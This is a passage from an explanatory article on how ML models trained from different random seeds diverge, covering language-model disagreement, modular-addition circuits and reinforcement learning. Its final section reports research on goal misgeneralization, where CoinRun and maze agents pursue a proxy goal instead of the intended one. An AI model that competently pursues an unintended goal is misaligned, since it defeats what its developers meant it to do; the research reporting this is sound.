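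| 256 to 2,000 | Context begins to matter | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | Context matters more and more | Falls slowly in the larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs' predictions got closer to the true probabilities even as they moved further from each other. This is possible because runs can improve in different ways. If one run first learns to predict recipes and another first learns to predict legal documents, the loss falls for both, but their predictions now differ on both kinds of text.

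In the last phase, larger models converged again faster. The smallest ones hardly converged, and ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The comparison may understate how well the largest models converged, since one of the five 410-million-parameter runs in *PolyPythias* was an outlier.

Convergence also depended on the word. Runs converged on frequent words and on function words such as "the", "she" and "of". They converged less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they ended further apart on infrequent words than they had been before training. Function words tend to be frequent, but a regression that considered these properties together supported the main results. The pattern makes sense because a rare word contributes little to the average loss, so runs can differ quite a lot on it and still score almost the same.

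Fehlauer and colleagues found similar late phases in the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Apart from the starting point, no saved copies exist from the first 20,000 steps, so they could not check the early phases.

### Models with billions of parameters

The best recent evidence on larger models comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. They studied several families of models, including Delphi, which has three seeds at each of eleven sizes up to 9.7 billion parameters. To measure disagreement, they combined the seeds into one predictor by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The disagreement is the amount by which combining the runs lowers the loss:

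disagreement = average loss of the runs − loss of the combined predictor

It equals the average divergence of the runs from the combined predictor, so it is zero if the runs all make the same predictions. The table shows four of the sizes, tested on web text from August 2026. Losses are per byte, or roughly per character.

| Parameters | Average loss | Disagreement | Share of avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
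| 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9% |
| 998 million | 0.583 | 0.025 | 10% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.520 | 0.021 | 11% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14% |

Disagreement fell by about half from the smallest Delphi model to the largest. It is roughly proportional to N^−0.2, where N is the number of parameters, so halving it takes a model about 32 times as large. The larger models also trained on much more text, so size alone may not explain the whole drop. In a separate family of small models that predict one character at a time, more training data barely changed disagreement after an early stage.

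The last column divides disagreement by the avoidable loss, which is the average loss minus the estimated H. This share rose because the errors the runs have in common shrank faster than their disagreement. The size of the rise is uncertain because nobody knows H exactly. With the lowest value Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider, the share would rise only from about 8% to 9%. The fall in disagreement does not depend on H.

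Disagreement between runs was higher on specialised material (chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs), in some cases several times higher, but it still tended to fall as the models got larger.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how early the differences arise. They trained one character-level model part of the way, then continued it several times with the remaining data in different orders. When the runs shared the first half of training, about 63% of the usual disagreement disappeared. Their fitted formula implies that sharing just the first tenth would remove about 31%, so early training has a disproportionate effect on the final model.

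Other studies at this scale offer less evidence. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained from three seeds had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Scores on a grammar test varied more, over a range of 1.6 points. Smith, Reddy and Schwab report in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* that variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model became more similar as training went on. Some of those variants also used different subsets of the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed.

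Fine-tuning can bring differences back even in a much larger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek. Two of the resulting models scored about 76 on average, while the third scored 68.7 and was worse at logic and instruction-following. All three wrote their reasoning in Greek every time. Three runs are too few to say how often such a drop occurs.

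Public studies rarely, if ever, retrain a frontier model from several seeds. Repeated runs are uncommon even for much smaller models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites comparisons of training methods at 1 to 8 billion parameters that ran each method only once. *ReScraper* (2026) repeats only its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, because pretraining is expensive. Another group trained ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the saved models are not public. Any claim that frontier models reach similar solutions across seeds is therefore largely an extrapolation from models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer.

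### How an average can hide two groups

Measures of average disagreement could also miss an ability that some runs acquire and others don't. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility for "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a jump in performance comes from the model's size or its random seed.

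Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers, writing the digits in reverse order, with 200 seeds at each size. The training examples had at most 35 digits and the test had 40. At many sizes the results formed two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low accuracy. If a fraction s of runs succeed, the average accuracy is

average = s × (average of successful runs) + (1 − s) × (average of failed runs)

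Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%. If a larger network raises the share of runs that succeed, s, from 0.45 to 0.55, the average score rises only from 43% to 52%. But the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%, and no run scores near the average. Someone who trained one network of each size would have a 30% chance of seeing a large jump and a 20% chance of concluding that the larger network was worse.

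The experiment followed much the same pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average across all runs changed more smoothly. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy also changed mostly gradually. But the split between failed and successful runs appeared abruptly. Every run failed below a certain width or depth, and some runs did very well slightly above it.

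In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds for each network size. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. Over part of the size range, wider networks were less likely to succeed, although the successful ones kept improving. As width increased, average accuracy fell and then rose again.

In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues often still found two groups when they looked at the probability that each model gave to the correct token at its worst position in the answer. They checked this because the scoring itself could create the two groups. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a small difference in skill could produce a large difference in score.

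They found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Full pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so they replaced the weights in its last layers with random ones and continued training in 20 separate runs on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10%, only some runs learned the format. At more than 20%, every run beat random guessing.

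A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format in every run where only 10% of the data was questions. This suggests that scale can remove such a split, though the larger model was also trained for five passes through the data instead of two. These runs are weaker evidence of underspecification than the addition runs, since a model that cannot answer in the right format presumably also has a higher loss on the training questions.

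Together, the results suggest that the seed most affects whether a model learns an ability when the model is barely large enough, or has barely enough examples, to learn it. A larger model may learn that ability with every seed but still learn a harder one with only some seeds.

### 278 runs with nearly the same loss

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested whether differences that are hard to see after pretraining can matter later. They pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, varying only the initial weights and the data order.

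The training text describes 5,175 real cities without giving their coordinates. Each city has a code, and the text contains statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. To do well on the seven tasks of this kind, a model has to work out something like a map.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test mixed cities from both groups. An answer within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct, so random answers would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10.

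The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but the best accuracy each model reached on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 of the 278 runs scored above 0.205, the level Yang and Park set as evidence of real generalization, and only 15 reached 0.30. The median model scored 0.89 on new questions from the fine-tuning source, but many models with high scores there failed on mixed questions.

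A 5% difference in loss could still matter, and runs with lower loss tended to generalize somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41). But the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 good ones, about what random selection would give. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached almost exactly the same loss. Accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and the runs that did well were largely those that did well after full pretraining (a correlation of 0.84).

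To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Yang and Park picked 43 pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for 90% in another set of seven models, but they had chosen those seven to include both very good and very bad runs.

Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explained why a pretraining seed did well. Yang and Park took ten runs, paired each one's initial weights with the data orders of the other nine, and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A run's original score was almost no help in predicting how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or its data order with other initial weights. They ran each combination only once, but the result suggests that no one could pick a good starting point in advance.

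### Copying what a model computes, or what it answers

At each layer, a network turns a token into a list of numbers (128 in these models), called its representation. Yang and Park suspected that the good runs arranged the cities better in these representations. They first tested whether a good map would be enough to raise accuracy on mixed questions. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but it stayed at 0.17 when they gave each city the coordinates of another city.

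Next, they tried to move a good run's map into a poor run. They continued the poor run's pretraining with an added penalty:

‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the poor run's representation of text x after the fifth of its six layers, and h_teacher(x) is the good run's. The penalty pulls h(x) towards h_teacher(x). They kept the penalty on during fine-tuning, which still included no mixed questions. For comparison, they trained the same poor runs to match the good run's next-token probabilities, which copies its outputs but not its representation.

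The table gives accuracy on mixed questions. The last column is for a model whose pretraining text never mentioned a city in the Americas together with a city elsewhere.

| Treatment | Poor run 1 | Poor run 2 | Groups kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Training the first two models to copy the good run's outputs made them more similar to it, raising agreement on the most likely next token from 81% to 83% and 84%. Giving output matching five times the weight raised accuracy only to 0.11 and 0.10. Extra training on statements that linked the two groups did not help the model that had never seen them together, and none of 25 such runs passed an accuracy of 0.205.

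The transfer was only partial, as the treated models remained well below the best runs. The method also depended on keeping the penalty during fine-tuning. Without the penalty, one poor run rose to 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13.

Yang and Park copied 274 different runs, called teachers, into the same poor run. The poor run's resulting accuracy correlated at 0.70 with how well each teacher generalized when it was fine-tuned with a penalty that limited changes to its representation. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the poor run's accuracy did not rise with the teachers' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.21). Ordinary fine-tuning can reshape a representation, so a run's final score depends on more than the representation it learned in pretraining.

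### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten Pythia seeds at 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about 400 invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. For 240 of these people, the training text also included the question of which country the person lives in. The stress test used the same question for the other 160, so a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

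After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. The ten larger models include the two unstable runs from *PolyPythias*, so their wider range does not show that differences grow with scale.

In the worst of the smaller models, copying a strong seed's representation at a late layer raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that held the model to its own original representation reached 0.26. In the larger models, copying from late layers beat this control in 22 of 24 settings. Again, copying outputs had little effect, even though the models afterward agreed with the strong seed on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

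An early attempt with the larger model used shallower layers and a stronger penalty, and did no better than the control. Yang and Park changed both settings after seeing this result. The later results are consistent across two weak seeds and two strong ones. They show that the transfer can work, but they don't establish that it works under most conditions.

### What similar outputs leave open

Two models with identical outputs on every possible input can respond differently to the same fine-tuning. For example, two models might each have four weights and output u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. In model A, all four weights are 1. In model B, u₁ is 10, v₁ is 0.1, and the other two are 1. Both models compute x₁ + x₂, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

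We now fine-tune both models on a single example, the input (1, 1) with label 3, using very small steps of gradient descent. Each product uv changes at a rate proportional to u² + v². This sum is 2 for both products in model A, so they grow equally and the model ends up computing 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. In model B it is about 100 for the first product and 2 for the second, so nearly all the change goes to the first feature and the model ends up computing roughly 1.98x₁ + 1.02x₂. Both models output 3 on the training example, but on (1, 0) model A outputs 1.5 and model B outputs about 1.98.

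Comparing two pretrained models by their loss or their answers therefore shows a developer how they behave now on the inputs tested, but it may not show how they will behave after further training. Yang and Park looked for a measurement of pretrained models that would identify the good runs without fine-tuning them. The best one they found was how easily a simple linear formula could extract the answers to the new task from a model's representations. The 27 models that scored highest on this measurement included seven of the 15 good runs, so it helped but missed more than half of them.

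## Do networks that give the same answers compute them in the same way?

Models A and B in the previous section gave identical outputs with different weights, but they were only an illustration. Networks that learn their weights in training might all work in much the same way internally. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained separately on similar tasks develop similar internal structures. If so, understanding one network would help a great deal in understanding the others. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that people who discuss the hypothesis often don't say what they mean by "similar".

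The best-studied test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because 14 is two more than 12. A modulus of n (12 on the clock) allows only n² possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. If two networks answer every question correctly, any difference between them must be internal.

### The Clock algorithm

A network first turns each input number into a list of numbers, called its embedding. After training, the embeddings often form a circle when plotted along suitable axes. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found this. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer could use such circles to add, and later researchers named this three-step method the Clock.

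First, the number a becomes the point (cos θ_a, sin θ_a), where

θ_a = 360° × ka/n

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the points go round the circle as a runs through all n values. An ordinary clock has n = 12 and k = 1, so consecutive hours are 30° apart.

Second, the network adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

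sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

Third, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c) and picks the highest.

For 8 + 6, the angles are 240° and 180°, and the points are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.866), which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours (1 and 3) get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

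The second step needs multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention. Attention scales the information passed from one token to another by an amount that depends on the tokens, so one quantity computed from the input multiplies another.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the attention in a small transformer with constant values, so that the network could only add the two embeddings at that stage. It still learned addition modulo 59, but by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

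It starts from the same circle and takes the midpoint of the two points. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), toward 7 o'clock. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is (0.866, 0.5), in the opposite direction, toward 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, and every other answer has its own line. The areas closest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza.

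The network therefore has to find the right line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do this, and they are easy to build from a network's ordinary units. If the midpoint is (x, y), a simple version calculates

u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

The point (u, v) then lies in roughly the direction θ_a + θ_b. For 8 and 6 it is (0.317, 0.612), at an angle of 63°, and the nearest hour is 2 o'clock, at 60°. For 1 and 1 it is (0.366, 0.707), at the same angle. Trained networks use more terms and get a better approximation. The score for an answer c is approximately

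|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, it answered 33% of questions correctly. With three it answered 91% correctly, and with all six it answered every question correctly.

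### Telling the two apart

Since the Pizza score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers and the Clock score does not, Zhong and colleagues define a measure called distance irrelevance:

q = (average spread of the right answer's score among pairs the same distance apart) / (its spread among all pairs)

The value of q is 0 when distance alone determines the score and close to 1 when distance makes no difference. The constant-attention network had a q of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for a similar network with normal attention.

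A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect of a small change in the first number's embedding with the effect of the same change in the second's. The Pizza method uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the effects should match and give a value of 1. The Clock method multiplies the embeddings together, so the effects generally differ. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the normal one 0.33.

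Zhong and colleagues also compared the formulas directly with the constant-attention network's scores. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that waves of the Clock type account for 81% of the variation even in artificial scores made with the Pizza formula, so the 75% does not mean that three-quarters of the network's computation followed the Clock formula.

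### What depends on architecture and what on the seed

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers between the two extremes. They replaced the normal attention matrix M with

rM + (1 − r)J

where J is a matrix of ones and r, the attention rate, runs from 0 to 1. Networks with a low r mostly learned the Pizza and those with a high r mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. When they also varied the width of the networks from 32 to 512, the boundary moved to a higher r in wider networks. Their explanation is that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may also be hybrids, with Clock circles and Pizza circles side by side.

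The boundary shows the effect of architecture, since these runs differed in width or attention as well as seed. There is much less evidence about the effect of the seed alone. At a width of 1,024 with full attention, Zhong and colleagues found a clear Pizza "after several tries", but they do not report the results of the other tries. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found no such variation across seeds in networks with a fixed design. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed, under each of several rules for updating the weights.

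The map of Clocks and Pizzas also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect held-out accuracy had embeddings that formed clean circles, and only 6% of four-layer ones did. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. McCracken and colleagues later found that such curves appear when the two plotted axes have different frequencies, so some of these shapes come from the choice of plot. But that can't explain all the missing circles, because Zhong and colleagues scored each axis separately when they tested for circles.

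The set of frequencies clearly does vary with the seed. McCracken and colleagues trained simple networks with 100,000 seeds, and each possible frequency turned up about equally often. Changing the frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle. On a 12-hour clock with frequency k = 5, the order becomes 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on, and the rest of the calculation works as before.

On another task, the seed can change which circuit, or set of connected parts, a network uses to compute its answer. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer that could learn any of three circuits for predicting a token from earlier examples in the same text. The initial weights determined which one it learned. To identify that circuit, the researchers kept only one circuit at a time and checked which gave the lowest loss.

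### One procedure or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This ancient theorem lets one replace a calculation with a large modulus by several with smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and any number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. To add 45 and 56 modulo 91, one can add their remainders separately:

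- Modulo 7, the remainders are 3 and 0, so the answer is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
- Modulo 13, the remainders are 6 and 4, so the answer is one of 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.

Only 10 is on both lists, and 45 + 56 is indeed 10 modulo 91.

The exact theorem doesn't help with a prime modulus such as 59, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. But a network can do something similar with waves. Suppose a unit in the network responds to the number a with strength cos(360° × 11a/n). If n is 66, the response peaks at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, so the unit detects exact divisibility by 6. If n is 67, the response is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, and it keeps weakening slowly over the next multiples of 6. The unit now picks out a set of numbers that are only roughly equivalent, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset.

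Each frequency therefore gives rough information about the answer, and the network combines them by adding up their scores:

h(c) = Σ cos(360° × kᵢ(a + b − c)/n)

where the sum runs over the network's m frequencies k₁ to k_m. The right answer scores m, because every term is 1. With a single frequency and n = 59, the best wrong answer would score 0.994, dangerously close to 1. With several frequencies, a wrong answer that does well on one usually does badly on another.

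McCracken and colleagues estimate that about ln n randomly chosen frequencies give a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least 16% of its own score. This is 4.1 frequencies for n = 59 and 8.5 for n = 4,999. The derivation relies on rough approximations, but the number of frequencies in trained networks grew about as slowly as it predicts, in both types of transformer and in simpler networks. The researchers also replaced the activity of individual units with fitted waves, and in most of the training setups, the networks still answered every question correctly.

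The evidence is weaker for the idea that networks tend to use frequencies that give exact remainders when the modulus allows them. This held for networks trained with n = 66 but not for those trained with n = 91.

The shared procedure is also loosely defined, requiring only that a network combine several waves that peak near the right answer. Zhong and colleagues had already described both of their networks as combining several circles, so the new account is compatible with the difference they measured but too general to show it. McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programmers implementing the same search algorithm with different data structures.

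### A shared shape

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the pure Clock does not occur naturally in these networks. They start from the finding that units in the first layer after attention receive an input close to cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′), where the phases φ and φ′ determine where the waves peak. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

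(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

Each unit then depends only on the two sums in brackets, whatever its phase. These sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. Plotting all possible pairs of inputs gives a filled disc. If the phases are unrelated, the units together depend on four separate coordinates, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A pure Clock would give a circle at this stage.

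Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation among first-layer units of the same frequency, and the plot was a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks with either kind of attention gave similar results. But networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus.

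The older measures still partly separate the two kinds of transformer. On gradient symmetricity, the statistical distance between them was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair of designs in the study. On distance irrelevance it was 0.21, compared with 1.25. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that a difference remains because, with normal attention, some first-layer units also respond directly to the sum a + b, as in the Clock. So the supposed Clock networks look more like Pizzas with some multiplication added.

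Whether two networks work "in the same way" therefore depends on the level at which one describes them:

| What one compares | Constant and normal attention | Different seeds, same design |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to every question | Same | Same |
| Overall strategy | Same, on McCracken and colleagues' account | Same, on McCracken and colleagues' account |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Usually a disc in both | Usually the same |
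| Effect of small changes to the embeddings | Often different | Varies, especially with normal attention |
| Frequencies | Vary with the seed | Usually different |

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a more formal criterion, under which two networks share an interpretation if both implement the same abstract program. Someone still has to choose the program, and a more detailed one will separate networks that a simpler one groups together.

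### Attention heads in Pythia-14M

Researchers can't test a language model on every possible input, but they can compare how models trained from different seeds learn a particular skill. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They compared a model's representations of the same word in pairs of sentences, and tested how well these comparisons predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The comparisons explained at most 15% of the variation in ratings for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and up to 60% for the best of the larger models.

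They also looked for attention heads, the separate units of attention within each layer, that direct attention from "lamb" back to "marinated". In the main version of the small model, two such heads were in layer 3. Disabling them reduced performance more than disabling other heads in that layer did, and the difference was about 21% of the intact model's performance.

Rivière and Trott then repeated the first part of the analysis on nine versions of the small model trained from different seeds. All nine improved sharply at similar points in training, and attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the models and in layer 4 in the others. They did not disable heads in these nine models, so it's less certain that the heads they found do the same job in each.

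### When an internal difference matters

Some internal differences are pure relabelling. If two attention heads in the same layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function. Moving a head from layer 3 to layer 4 is a real change, because the head can now use layer 3's output, but the model's behaviour may stay the same. Methods for finding circuits can also exaggerate differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a search may return circuits that have different parts but are interchangeable, an effect it calls "phantom specialization".

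The unaltered Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the constant-attention network got every question wrong at certain distances between the two numbers, while the normal network's accuracy did not depend on distance. An engineer who wanted to shrink one of these networks would need to know which kind it was.

Even the frequency k could matter after further training. On a 12-hour clock, the number 8 sits between 7 and 9 when k = 1, but between 3 and 1 when k = 5. A new task that treats neighbouring numbers alike might be easier to learn from the first arrangement. None of these studies tested this, but it is plausible because Yang and Park improved generalization by copying representations between seeds.

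In smaller networks, the arrangement of the numbers can affect ordinary accuracy too. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained networks with two-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 17, using 100 random starts for each of several strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Some runs arranged the numbers in a circle, and many others in a roughly regular grid. At the strength that produced the most circles, the 18 circular runs averaged 60% accuracy on held-out questions and the other 82 averaged 47%. Here a developer could choose the run with the best held-out score.

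The ordinary test cannot distinguish two mechanisms that differ only on inputs it leaves out. In the main Pythia-14M model, both of the heads in layer 3 attend to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb". A model that relied on the second head could therefore fail to use the clue in the longer phrase. Rivière and Trott had no human ratings for the altered sentences and did not try them on the other nine seeds, so nobody yet knows whether the seeds differ in how well they handle such phrases.

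## Do agents trained on the same reward come to pursue different goals?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely, until the agent has a policy (a rule for choosing its next action) that earns a lot of reward.

A reward for completing a task doesn't specify the method, so training runs with different random seeds can learn different methods. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole. Some policies dropped the peg above the hole and grasped it again to turn it around, which worked in simulation but often failed on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several seeds and kept the policy that succeeded most often when they added random errors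 to its movements. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that makes separately trained policies up to 100 times more alike, by the paper's own measure, while they still earn competitive rewards, so the differences were evidently not necessary for high reward.

The robots all put the peg in the hole, but in some environments the reward doesn't even determine which goal the agent pursues.

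### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. Pursuing the coin and pursuing the end of the level therefore earned the same reward, just as the two features in the first example always had the same value.

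They then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies has a different problem, because it has lost its abilities as well. The reward itself was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the coin as its example, distinguishes goal misgeneralization from cases where developers specify the wrong goal.

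An agent that ignores the coin will still often hit it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it survived more often. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

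Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents with ten seeds and found that their average reward hardly changed when the coin was invisible. If half of the seeds had produced coin-seekers, hiding the coin would have lowered the average, so the seeds seem to have agreed. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin weakly influenced their agents, since they missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have. They also report that overall behaviour was consistent across seeds.

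The reward cannot explain this agreement, because a coin-seeking agent would have received just as much of it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended one. Another of their experiments fits the idea about feedback. They rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where opening a chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues did not test which property of a substitute goal matters most.

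In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have hit it by accident in perhaps half of those levels, so it would have lost reward in only about 1% of all levels, but that was enough to change the result of training. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level produced agents that could find it anywhere.

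Other environments needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on the cheese's position unless it could appear across quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy with the wrong goal can stay within a given tolerance of the best reward if situations that would expose the wrong goal are rare enough in training.

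### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, as if it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

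They measured each agent's preference and capability separately. Preference for an object is the share of 1,000 test mazes in which the agent reached that object first. They counted 80% as a full preference, because an agent heading for one object steps on an invisible second one about 20% of the time. Capability is the average number of steps the agent took to reach either object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. A difference in preference is most worrying when both agents are capable.

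The first 100 agents trained on the yellow line and differed only in seed, which set the initial weights and the random mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and a few capable ones had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the green line and others to the yellow gem. Both groups mostly remained capable, and which object an agent pursued depended only on the seed.

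The explanation they propose lies in how computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
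| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent can earn the same reward by learning to find the yellow line from either the red or the green channel. Given a choice between a green line and a gem, an agent that uses the red channel can't detect the line, so it goes to the gem. One that uses the green channel can detect both objects and tends to choose the line, whose shape is familiar. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

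The original mazes had textured backgrounds, whose colours were spread unevenly across the channels. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. The textured backgrounds were therefore probably part of the reason nearly all the original agents preferred the gem to the red line.

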